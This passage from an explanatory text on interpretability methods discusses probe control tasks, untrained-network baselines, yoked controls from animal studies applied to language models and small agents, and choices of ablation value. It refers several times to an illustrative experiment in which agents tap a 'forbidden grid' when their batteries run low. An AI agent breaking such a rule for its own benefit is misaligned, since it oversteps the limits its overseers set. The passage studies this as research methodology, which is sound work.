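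Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), as earlier studies had also found, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and can use their identity as a clue to the part-of-speech tag. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy does not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

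### Why shuffling the labels is not enough

A simpler control permutes the training labels across all the examples. One occurrence of "cat" might then have a verb's tag and the next a preposition's. A flexible probe may still fit the training examples, but nothing it learns from them will help with new sentences. If a probe trained on the real labels does much better on new sentences, the activity is associated with the tags, and the score is not just due to some tags being common. Repeating the shuffle many times would give a p-value of the kind described in the previous section.

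Both of the probes above would pass this test easily. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that has learned each word's usual tag will do well on new sentences, and shuffling the labels destroys that pattern along with everything else. The control task instead gives each word an arbitrary tag that stays the same in the test sentences, so it measures how well the probe can do by learning labels word by word. When selectivity is low, high accuracy is weak evidence of what the network contributed, though the association may still be true.

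The control task requires items that recur, as words do. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. Applying it to guilt and blame is harder still, because they concern a whole situation, and the same situation seldom occurs twice.

### What is wrong with memorising?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) consider the control task an odd standard in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The task gives each word a single tag, although a real English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solver is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Choosing a probe for its selectivity thus favours one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to favour such a probe, since people also have to memorise a great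 deal to learn a language.

They propose to measure information instead. If T is the tag and R is the network's activity, the information that R carries about T is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before looking at the activity, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The researcher cannot compute H(T | R) directly, but she can measure H_q, the probe's average surprise at the correct tags, which is never smaller. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth, while a deliberately weak one merely underestimates the information. On this view she should use the most accurate probe she can find, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a network encoding the answer.

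Pimentel and colleagues replace the control task with a control function, which removes information from the activity, such as everything except the word's identity. They then measure how much information about the property is lost. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, in eleven languages. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and by less than 9%. It gave more about the grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by about 12% at most.

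Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under this approach, a network's activity contains exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, provided no two sentences produce exactly the same activity. In that case, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activity. This argument doesn't require the network to be good at its task, so it should apply equally to a network with random weights. The total amount of information therefore cannot show that a network learned anything.

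Training can still make the information easier to extract for a probe with limited size and limited data. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of this "ease of extraction", and their results show why one is needed. In six languages, they estimated that BERT contained slightly less information about parts of speech than fastText. The true amount cannot be lower for BERT, but the probes had too little data to find everything in its activity.

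Under this critique, memorising no longer counts against a probe, but selectivity is still useful as a rough guide to how readily a probe can extract a property compared with an arbitrary one. Belinkov reports later work that found control tasks and control functions to be almost equivalent as criteria, both in theory and in practice. He also describes Voita and Titov's proposal to combine accuracy and effort in one number, the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to someone who already had the activity. The code is shorter when the property is easier to extract.

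### The control score depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes that only the probe can learn the random tags. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption with GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. They used two ordinary probes and a method without a separate classifier. For that method, they trained 200 artificial tokens to place in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself would produce the tag. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights.

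| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Reset GPT-2, real tags | Reset GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Always guessing the commonest tag | 12.6% | 6.6% | 12.6% | 6.6% |

Resetting the network lowered accuracy on random tags for all three methods, so this accuracy does not depend only on the method. To attach an arbitrary tag to a word, a probe has to recognise the word, which is easier with a trained network's activity. Hewitt and Liang's earlier results showed a smaller effect of this kind. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second.

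The two baselines also rank the methods differently. On trained GPT-2 the prompt has the lowest selectivity (19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe), but on the reset copy it is barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues rely on the reset copy to conclude that prompting learns little by itself. That doesn't quite follow, because a prompt works through the network's own layers, and reset layers may be too noisy for any prompt to have much effect, as they acknowledge. The prompt can learn arbitrary material from the labels when it acts through a working network, since it got random tags right three times in four when the layers were intact.

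For a given probe and network, selectivity still indicates how much of the score the probe could have reached by memorising words from the network's activity. But selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe's capacity, so a difference in selectivity between two networks may only mean that words are easier to identify in one of them.

### Untrained networks

The reset copy of GPT-2 is an untrained-network baseline, which separates the effect of training from the effect of the architecture. A probe with hidden layers recovered 47.9% of real tags from it, almost four times the score from guessing. Random weights scramble the input but leave different words partly distinguishable, so the probe can learn the usual tags for the words it can tell apart. A researcher who compared 47.9% only with guessing would credit the network with grammatical knowledge it could not have. Training GPT-2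 raised this probe's score from 47.9% to 94.0%.

Untrained networks can come much closer than that. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose context layers, which combine information from neighbouring words, had random weights. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3% on this version and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Both versions used the trained ELMo's word representations, so the comparison tests only what the context layers learned. They added little because the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech. On a task that depends more on context, finding the word that each word attaches to grammatically, the partly random version scored 79.9% and ELMo's first layer 89.7%. Anyone who reports an untrained baseline should say which weights were random.

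A probe given too many training examples can also score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In an experiment by Zhang and Bowman that Hewitt and Liang discuss, probes identified parts of speech almost equally accurately from trained and untrained networks until the experimenters reduced the probes' training data. The probes then did significantly better on the trained networks. We would expect this if training mainly makes information easier to extract.

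Some of these difficulties don't apply to the synergistic core mentioned earlier, which untrained language models lack. That study measured synergy directly from the activity of the attention heads, so it used no probe that could have learned the property from labels.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one cannot show whether the trained network learned a property or inherited it from its training data. If a probe for guilt worked on a trained language model and failed on a copy with its weights reset, the model could still have acquired its representation of guilt from text about guilty people.

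### The wording of the input

A probe will use any difference between two sets of inputs, including differences the researcher isn't studying. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses an example from attempts to detect whether a model's training data included the questions on a test. The usual approach compares the suspect texts with texts the model cannot have seen, often because they were written later. But texts from different periods also differ in topic and style, and classifiers with no access to the model have separated such sets well. The obvious baseline is therefore a classifier that uses only the text.

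Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a study of how language models judge responsibility and blame. Its 7,639 questions concern stories with bad outcomes. In one story, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which. The strike injures workers who are cleaning inside one of the buildings. The platoon leader and the soldier who fires know the workers are there, but the general doesn't. Psychological theories of attribution hold that how far each person should be held responsible depends on factors such as intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control over the outcome, and obligation.

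Yu and colleagues trained linear probes for these five factors on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each probe by averaging its accuracy on cases with the factor and its accuracy on cases without it, so chance is 50%. For the constructed stories, they tested each probe on a type of story absent from its training data, such as traffic accidents. Memorising plots would not help with a new type, so this test partly controls for memorisation of whole situations, as the control task does for words. Scores for intention and obligation approached 90% in the three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Foreknowledge was harder to decode, particularly in the two smallest models.

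Three controls accompanied the probes:

- With shuffled training labels, accuracy stayed near 50% in all five models, so the real scores depend on a genuine association.
- A random projection compressed each layer's activity into 64 random mixtures of its numbers. The full activity generally gave better results. Since the mixtures still come from the model's activity, Yu and colleagues treat this as a test of what compression loses, not as a chance baseline.
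- A text classifier replaced the activity with the frequencies of strings of three to five characters in the story, giving more weight to strings that are rare in other stories. The probes beat it across most layers in the three larger models, but not in the two smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

The text classifier matters most, because the story has to express each factor somehow, for example by saying that the general is "unaware" of the workers. For the two smallest models, above-chance scores are thus poor evidence that the model did more than preserve the wording. The larger models did better, but the comparison favoured them because they had read both the story and the question, while the classifier received only the story. The story is identical whether the question is about the general or the soldier, so the classifier had to give the same answer about foreknowledge for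 both. Some of the models' advantage could come simply from detecting which person the question named. A fairer baseline would give the classifier the question too.

The probes may also have picked up a statement in the model's written reasoning that the general did not know, because they read activity after the model had written that reasoning and just before it gave its verdict. Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Average accuracy was 73.8% there and 71.1% at the later point, so the written reasoning was not the source of the result. None of these controls shows where the factors came from. Human writing is full of arguments about who knew what and who is to blame, and the model most likely inherited the factors from it.

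The text classifier's score is an estimate with its own error, so subtracting it from the probe's score does not give the network's exact contribution. When Braun re-estimated his correction for surface differences on new random splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled distribution he was using to judge significance. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the correction as exact, and 0.0745 when he allowed for this variation.

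### Decodable does not mean used

A probe is a separate classifier that the researcher attaches to the network, so even if it beats every baseline, the network's later layers may not use what it reads. Belinkov describes an experiment he did with Ravichander and Hovy, which trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the networks' task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activity.

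Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a property matters. For each of five linguistic properties, Li and colleagues removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that were most important for decoding it, then measured how much the model's error in predicting text rose. Part of speech had the highest decoding accuracy, but removing its heads raised the error by 3.79, compared with 4.22 for the heads used to decode names of people, organisations and the like. However, removing 96 random heads raised the error by 3.52, so most of the damage had nothing to do with any particular property. The selected heads may also have carried other information.

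Yu and colleagues tested whether models use the properties that probes read from them by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activity while it runs. They shifted the activity along the direction a probe had found for a property such as intention, and checked whether the model's judgement of responsibility or blame moved as attribution theory predicts. An edit passed if it moved the judgement the predicted way in significantly more than half of the questions, compared with no edit, with a random direction of the same size, and with a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both judgements, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. These directions can therefore affect the judgement, although the model might not rely on them without steering.

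Five models, two judgements and five factors give 50 combinations at each depth. At 60% depth, 33 of them passed. Only nine passed at the final layer, where editing the factors seldom changed the verdict even though the probes could still read them well. The test counted an unchanged answer as a failure, so some of the failed edits may have had an effect too weak to change the answer.

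## How can a signal be kept while its link to the system is cut?

Steering changes the activity inside a network, but a researcher can instead change the signals that reach it. The simplest way to test whether a signal matters is to switch it off, but that changes two things at once. If Mohammadi and Yavari's agents stopped receiving guilt sentences, they would lose a signal that depends on their own behaviour and also read less text about guilt. Either change could affect how often they tap the forbidden grid. A yoked control separates the two by giving the system a signal of the same kind, either its partner's or one with the same statistics, that doesn't depend on the system's own behaviour.

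### Two dogs and one working panel

The best-known yoked control comes from an experiment that the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. Pairs of dogs in harnesses received a series of electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end every shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner received the same number of shocks, of the same duration, but its panel did nothing. A day later, each dog went into a box where it could escape shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs with a working panel learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes this experiment before applying the same design to a language model.

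If Seligman and Maier had compared the yoked dogs only with unshocked dogs, the shocks themselves could have explained the yoked dogs' failure. But the partners with working panels received the same shocks and learned normally, so the explanation has to involve control. Seligman and Maier called the failure learned helplessness because they thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. They later revised this account, proposing that passivity is the default response to uncontrollable shock and that dogs with control learn to overcome it.

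### Church's objection

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that the yoked design is biased because the two animals are different individuals, and the one that controls the outcomes times them to suit itself.

An invented example shows how this can produce a false result. Suppose half of all dogs are sensitive and half are hardy. A sensitive dog presses the panel after one second, and each second of shock does it three units of harm. A hardy dog waits three seconds, and each second does it one unit of harm. Suppose also that control has no effect on the harm. Random pairing then gives four equally common combinations:

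| Dog with control | Yoked dog | Length of shock | Harm to dog with control | Harm to yoked dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 1 second | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitive | Hardy | 1 second | 3 | 1 |
| Hardy | Sensitive | 3 seconds | 3 | 9 |
| Hardy | Hardy | 3 seconds | 3 | 3 |

The dogs with control suffer 3 units on average and the yoked dogs suffer 4, even though control does nothing. Testing more pairs only gives a more precise estimate of this false difference. Random assignment doesn't remove it either, because even though both groups have the same mix of sensitive and hardy dogs, only the dogs with control get shocks that fit their own temperament.

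The bias disappears in the two rows where the dogs are alike. Two copies of a neural network with the same weights are identical when the experiment begins, so every pair belongs to those rows. As Schulz points out, the copies later differ only because of the manipulation and random draws, and random draws do not systematically favour either copy.

Animal researchers can get some of this benefit by using one animal as its own partner. In an experiment in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, a mouse received a footshock after every eighth press of one lever. The experimenters recorded the timing of the shocks and replayed it while the same mouse had access to a second lever, which had no effect on the shocks. The mouse should press both levers less if the shocks only made it fearful, but avoid only the first lever if it had learned that pressing caused them.

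### A bias that identical copies do not remove

Church and Lerner raised a different problem in a dispute over whether the spinal cord can learn without the brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) explains it. Experimenters cut the connection between a rat's brain and its lower spinal cord, so the rat could not feel its hind legs. They then shocked one leg whenever it dropped far enough to touch a salt solution, and the shock made the leg lift. A yoked rat received shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg was. Rats that controlled their shocks behaved differently from yoked rats, and early researchers took this as evidence of learning.

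Two identical machines that cannot learn would also show a difference, because of the rule that times the shocks. Suppose each leg lifts when shocked and then sinks at a slightly variable speed. The leg with control gets a shock as soon as it touches the solution, so it spends almost no time there. About half the time the yoked leg sinks first, and it then stays in the solution until the other leg sinks and triggers the next shock.

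Grau and colleagues therefore chose a measure for which the machine makes the opposite prediction. For each minute of training they calculated how long the leg stayed up on average:

$$\text{average time up} = \frac{60\ \text{seconds} - \text{time in the solution}}{\text{number of lifts} + 1}$$

A machine with control would lift its leg more often than its yoked partner, so each lift should, if anything, be shorter. Among the real rats, only those with control kept their legs up for longer and longer. But at very high shock intensities, even these rats behaved like the machine.

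Another remedy is to test all the animals later under the same conditions. *Metaplasticity and behavior* reports a test in which every rat could now control the shock. Rats that had controlled it before learned faster than rats with no earlier shocks, while the yoked rats failed to learn. The timing rule was the same for all the rats in this test, so it cannot explain the difference.

### An echo from another game

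In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used yoking to test whether agents had learned to monitor their own messages. They do not claim that the agents are conscious. The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. They learned without human text, so they could not have inherited the behaviour from it.

Two agents play a game of ten steps. Each has a private state s (0, 1 or 2) and a context number c (0 to 5). At every step t, an agent sends one of six tokens or stays silent, and chooses one action for its own state and another for its partner's. The correct action is

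$$a^* = (s + c + t) \bmod 3$$

where s is the state in question and c is the context of the agent that is acting. For example, if the partner's state is 2 and the agent's own context is 4, the correct action at step 3 is the remainder when 9 is divided by 3, which is 0. An agent sees its own state only at the start and never sees its partner's, so it has to remember the one and learn the other from messages. The two agents share a reward for correct actions, and each pays a small cost whenever it speaks. The reward doesn't specify what any token means, and separately trained pairs settled on different codes.

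Late in training, the channel replaced a quarter of the messages with random tokens. In one version of the game, an echo line showed each agent, at the next step, the token that had been sent in its name. An agent that saw the wrong token could speak again to correct the error. In ten training runs with one pair each, agents were on average 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak after a corrupted echo than after a clean one. The partner that had received the corrupted message showed no such change. Agents spoke after more than 20% of corruptions in three runs, about 9.5% in five, and fewer than 2% in two.

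To find out whether this response needed the echo during training, Wu and Xiao trained ten more pairs with the echo line fixed on silence. These pairs communicated almost as well but did not show the response (a change of −0.2 points), so memory and the ability to communicate do not produce it by themselves. However, a probe for whether the previous message had been corrupted eventually worked in the no-echo agents. It did no better than always answering "no" during the early steps, but reached 91% by step 6 and 96% by step 9, about the same as in agents trained with an echo. Wu and Xiao think the no-echo agents worked out indirectly, over several steps, that the message had been corrupted.

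Fixing the feedback line on silence removes its information about the agent's messages, but it also removes any variation in the tokens. Agents might learn to speak up in response to any line of changing tokens. To test this, Wu and Xiao trained ten yoked pairs. They ran 65,536 games side by side and showed each agent its own token from the same step of a neighbouring game, using the same neighbour throughout. The line therefore matched the real echo in its mix of tokens at every step, its amount of silence and corruption, and its coherent order. It differed only in being unrelated to the game in progress.

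They also trained five pairs in a broadcast condition, in which each agent saw its own token and its partner's in random order and without labels, so no input slot was reserved for "self".

To compare the conditions, Wu and Xiao changed one token in an agent's input at step 2 and measured how much the probability of speaking rose at the next step. They kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. The table also gives the effect of changing the partner's token and how much communication improved an agent's accuracy about its partner's state. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

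| Condition | Feedback during training | Pairs | Change in speaking, own token altered | Change in speaking, partner's token altered | Accuracy gained from communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With echo | Own last message | 10 | +0.231 | −0.001 | +0.542 |
| No echo | Constant silence | 10 | about 0 | −0.003 | +0.524 |
| Yoked | Own message from another game | 10 | about 0 | +0.001 | +0.525 |
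| Broadcast | Both messages, unlabelled | 5 | +0.235 | +0.070 | +0.522 |

(The figure for the echo is larger here than the 11.8 points above because the tests measure the response differently.)

Communication improved accuracy by a similar amount in every row, so the missing responses are not due to a failure to learn the game. The yoked result shows that a varied stream of tokens is not enough to produce the responses. Changing a token on the line moved the yoked agents' internal state only 2.8% as far as changing the partner's token did, so they had learned to ignore the line.

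The broadcast result shows that the agents didn't need a labelled input slot to tell their own token from their partner's. They responded much more to a change in their own token than to a change in their partner's, so they had learned the distinction, although not perfectly. This difference remained in games where both agents had just spoken, so counting silences doesn't explain it. The agents may have compared each token with the one they had chosen, or recognised their own code by its typical tokens, and Wu and Xiao don't rule out either.

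Before they had the yoked and broadcast results, Wu and Xiao fixed a rule for interpreting the yoked condition. They would credit the yoked agents with the same mechanism if their mean response was at least half the with-echo response, at least four in five runs went the same way, and altering the agent's own token had more effect than altering its partner's. They would report no evidence of the mechanism if the mean was at most a fifth of the with-echo response and the agent's own token had no consistent advantage, and they required ten runs for this verdict. The with-echo response was 0.231, which put the lower cutoff at about 0.046. The yoked response was 0.0000017, so far below the cutoff that the rule made little difference. It would have mattered more for a response of 0.06, which they could otherwise have called "almost absent" or "partly preserved" as they preferred.

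### What the environment supplied

A plainer description could be that the agents learned to use an informative input and ignore an uninformative one. Yoking can't rule out that description, because it removes the line's usefulness together with its link to the agent. But to use the echo, the network has to compare the returned token with the one the agent chose, because the returned token is an ordinary token that indicates an error only if the two differ.

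Wu and Xiao present another test as evidence for this comparison. In one condition they replaced the message itself, and the echo accurately returned the replacement. In the other they sent the right message but falsified the echo. Both conditions raised speaking by 0.141, and they conclude that the agent compares the echo with its intention, not with what was actually sent. This describes the situation correctly, but the two increases were guaranteed to be equal. At the next step the agent receives the same kind of input in both conditions, a token different from its choice, and it has no other information yet about what its partner received.

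A variant with changing states is more informative than the original game, where an agent's state never changes and an agent that repeats its last message whenever the echo is wrong would look competent. In five further runs, an agent's state sometimes changed just as its previous message came back wrong. Wu and Xiao looked at cases where repeating the old message, copying the echo and reporting the new state would each require a different token. In the four runs with enough such cases, the agents reported the new state with a probability of 0.999.

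Wu and Xiao let the agent send an extra message after a mismatch but sometimes gave its partner a yoked token instead. The real message improved the partner's accuracy by 25 points after a mismatch at step 1, 7.9 points (95% interval 2.9 to 12.9) at step 2, and only about one point at step 3. The agents' tendency to speak also fell across these steps, from 0.36 to 0.16 to 0.03, so they spoke mostly when it was useful.

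The environment included a feedback line, errors that made the line worth monitoring, a penalty that made silence the default, and a shared reward that made corrections worthwhile. Wu and Xiao note that the yoked agents had the same reward and did not develop the response, so the reward was not enough without a relevant echo. The response counts as learned in the sense used here because neither the reward nor the architecture specified it. But the designers built a game in which the response would be useful, so the study is evidence only about what agents learn in such a game.

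### Yoked copies of a language model

Schulz used yoking to study the lasting effects of having control over rewards. Pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, played a game in which each copy answered A or B twice. One copy in each pair, the contingent copy, received a reward with probability 0.9 after answering B and then A, and with probability 0.1 after any other sequence. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a penalty of 0.2 for answering B first, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

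After 64 training updates of eight games each, Schulz kept only the copies' weights. He then trained them on a new version of the game with different answer symbols, using each of the four possible sequences as the correct one in a separate run. A copy's gain was its average performance during this training minus its performance at the start. The contingent copies gained 4.02 percentage points more expected reward, after costs, than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The difference was positive in all eight pairs. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight would have the same sign with probability 2/256 (p = 0.0078). The contingent copies learned faster, but both groups reached about the same level after 16 updates.

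Schulz repeated the experiment from eight separately trained starting models and found an advantage of 3.02 points. With Qwen3-1.7B, which is about three times as large, the advantage was 3.90 points.

A difference between twins could mean that control helped one or that its absence harmed the other. To find out which, Schulz added reference copies that received no rewards during the first game. Their only training update was on another game, and the copies in every other condition made that update too. The contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies (interval 3.29 to 4.34). The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies (interval −0.22 to 1.50), so any harm was slight. Control therefore helped the copies, whereas in the 1967 experiment the yoked dogs did worse than the unshocked ones. The rats with severed spinal cords showed both effects. A yoked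 experiment needs a third group because these patterns can't be distinguished by comparing the twins alone.

The advantage may have come from the answers the copies practised rather than directly from control. The contingent copies had answered B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for the yoked copies. Schulz trained another set of copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers without receiving the rewards for individual games. These copies gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the contingent copies.

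A second experiment removed the difference in practice by training both copies in each of 16 pairs on the same answers, which Schulz had written in advance. In every update, two of the eight games contained B and then A, and there were exactly two rewards. One copy always received them for B and then A. The other received them in two randomly chosen games, so only about one reward in four fell on that sequence. No answer was penalised. The copies then learned an unfamiliar task with three answers in a row. Those whose rewards had depended on the answers gained 8.67 points more than the others (7.71 to 9.45), and they gained more in all 16 pairs.

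With the answers and the number of rewards equal, the assignment of rewards must have made the difference. "Control" may not be the right name for this, since neither copy chose its answers in the second experiment. Schulz uses the word only in its animal-learning sense, to mean that outcomes depend on actions. Rewards that always follow one sequence also push the weights in a consistent direction, while the pushes from randomly assigned rewards partly cancel out. Schulz leaves open whether a consistent push would be enough. The imitating copies suggest that it might account for much of the effect, since they had a consistent target and no rewards of their own.

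Testing the copies' answers before the new task would not have shown the advantage. On two of the four sequences in the first experiment, the contingent copies started behind their twins and overtook them within four updates. Schulz traced the advantage to how a training step changes the answers. He approximated each copy by its starting answers and its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change those answers. This approximation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points for the four sequences, close to the actual ones. The predicted advantage almost disappeared when he gave both twins the same Jacobian but kept their different starting answers, and it reversed when he swapped their Jacobians.

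### Noise instead of a replay

A yoked signal doesn't have to come from a real partner. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, replaced a network's actions with artificial noise to test whether a network can learn to distinguish changes it causes from changes in the outside world. A small recurrent network predicted four wave-like signals. In the causal version, the network's internal state determined an action, and the action changed one of the signals. In the control version, the action came from a random process with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. In its standard form, such a process is

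$$a_t = \mu + \varphi\,(a_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

where μ is the mean, φ sets how strongly each value resembles the previous one, and ε is fresh noise at every step. The action still affects the signal, but the network no longer decides it.

Ye then disconnected the action from the signal. The causal network recovered 74.8% of its earlier prediction accuracy and the control network 57.2%. In another experiment, Ye used an additional training signal to teach both versions to represent whether an action was under way, and both reached over 90% accuracy. After Ye removed this training signal, the causal version kept 94.9% accuracy and the control fell to 53.9%, close to guessing. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own action only if the representation helps it to predict.

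That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Ye froze all the weights when removing the training signal, so the network could not gradually lose a representation it no longer needed. The fall must have another cause. The control network's accuracy may have depended on continual adjustment to the most recent labels, which stopped when the weights were frozen. Ye also says that all but one of the tables report a single training run, and gives no measure of variation between runs for either comparison.

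The noise is also an imperfect substitute for the causal network's actions. Those actions depend on the network's internal state, which follows regular waves, so they probably have a regular pattern too. The random process matches how quickly the actions change but would not reproduce such a pattern, and its fresh noise is unpredictable by design. The causal network may have done better because its actions were easier to predict, whether or not it mattered that they were its own. Replaying another causal network's actions would be a better test of that, but if both networks follow the same waves, the replayed actions will still be related to the signals the recipient is predicting.

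| | Replay of a real signal | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves | The whole series, including its patterns and rare events | Only the statistics the researcher chose to match |
| Removes | The match with the recipient's own current behaviour | That match, and every pattern the researcher did not list |
| Can hide a real effect | If both systems follow the same timetable or outside events, so that part of the link survives | If the process retains a dependence on the recipient's own state |
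| Can create a false effect | If the signal suits the system that produced it, as in Church's objection | If the system responds to the artificial signal's unusual pattern |

Both methods could be applied to the guilt experiment. In a replay, an agent would receive the guilt sentences from another agent's run. If all agents tap the grid when their batteries run low, usually late in the game, many of the replayed sentences would still arrive soon after the agent's own taps. Using sentences from a run with a different pattern of shortages would reduce this overlap, and the researcher could report how often a sentence still followed a tap. Matched noise would resemble the shuffle of turns described earlier, but the sentences would still tend to cluster. It would remove the timing that the runs share, but it would also change when in the game the sentences appear.

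Like that shuffle, both methods can produce an impossible history, in which a guilt sentence contradicts the record of what the agent did. Wu and Xiao's networks could learn during training to ignore an irrelevant line, but a language model that is already trained might respond to the contradiction itself. The researcher could reduce this problem by giving both groups the same sentence, which would report guilt without naming the act.

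## What does removing a part show?

Ablation, unlike yoking, removes a part altogether. This is simple in the guilt experiment, where a researcher can delete the few lines of code that make up the guilt variable. It is harder in a neural network, because later layers take in a number from every unit at every step. The researcher therefore has to replace the unit's output with another number, and the result can depend on which number she chooses.

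### What to write in its place

A unit that helps a language model judge statements might have an activity of 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. Zero ablation sets the unit to 0, which assumes that zero carries no information. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which assumes that the average is neutral. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly chosen input, which assumes that this value will fit with the rest of the activity.

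Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. They pair each statement with a partner that differs only in whether it is true, and give a replacement value v the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where m is halfway between the unit's activity on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner minus its activity on the original. A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. The imagined unit would receive these doses:

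| Replacement | Value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean, if three in four statements are true | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample from a true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Setting this unit's activity to zero does not silence it, because the later layers then receive a signal of falsehood twice as strong as any false statement produces. That signal is wrong on true statements and strengthens the correct answer on false ones. The unit's activity is never 0 in ordinary running, so training did not prepare the later layers for it. Replacing the activity with its mean leaves half the correct signal on true statements, because the set contains more true statements than false ones. Resampling uses only values that occur naturally, but a single draw may change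 nothing or reverse the signal, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a part's output on input x into its average μ and its variation δ(x) around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). A part with a large, constant output can therefore look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. Only the variation matters for a claim that the part gives the model information about the current input.

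The choice between zeroing and replacing with the mean can matter less when researchers ablate weights instead of activity. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights with their overall mean gave nearly the same results as zeroing them, because the mean was tiny compared with the weights.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can do harm. It deletes information about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false information, or information that conflicts with the rest of the activity. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

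$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the part held at the value a, and 𝓛 measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and does at least as much average damage as the best of them. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

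Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the replacement value.

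The least damaging constant depends on the inputs, though. If a researcher tests a guilt-related unit only on turns that follow a transgression, both that constant and the mean will be close to the unit's usual value on those turns. Replacing the unit's value with either one will then change almost nothing, even if the model relies on the unit. The test inputs therefore have to include turns without a transgression.

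A network can behave normally after an intervention even when its internal activity is abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three other common ways of editing a network's activity and found that all three pushed the activity away from its natural range, even where the model still behaved as intended.

### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

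Removing a part tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher keeps the part and ablates everything else. This replaces far more of the network, so the choice of replacement matters even more. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the circuit thought to produce a prediction preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when zeros replaced the rest of the model, but in only 3% when resampled values did. Zeroing the rest also removed the components that counteracted the prediction, which made the circuit look more capable than it was.

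Necessity alone is weak evidence that a part has a particular job. Imagine an agent that scores 90 both for leaving the forbidden grid alone and for planning its battery use. Its scores after two separate removals might be:

| | Restraint | Battery planning |
|---|---|---|
| Part A removed | 40 | 88 |
| Part B removed | 86 | 45 |

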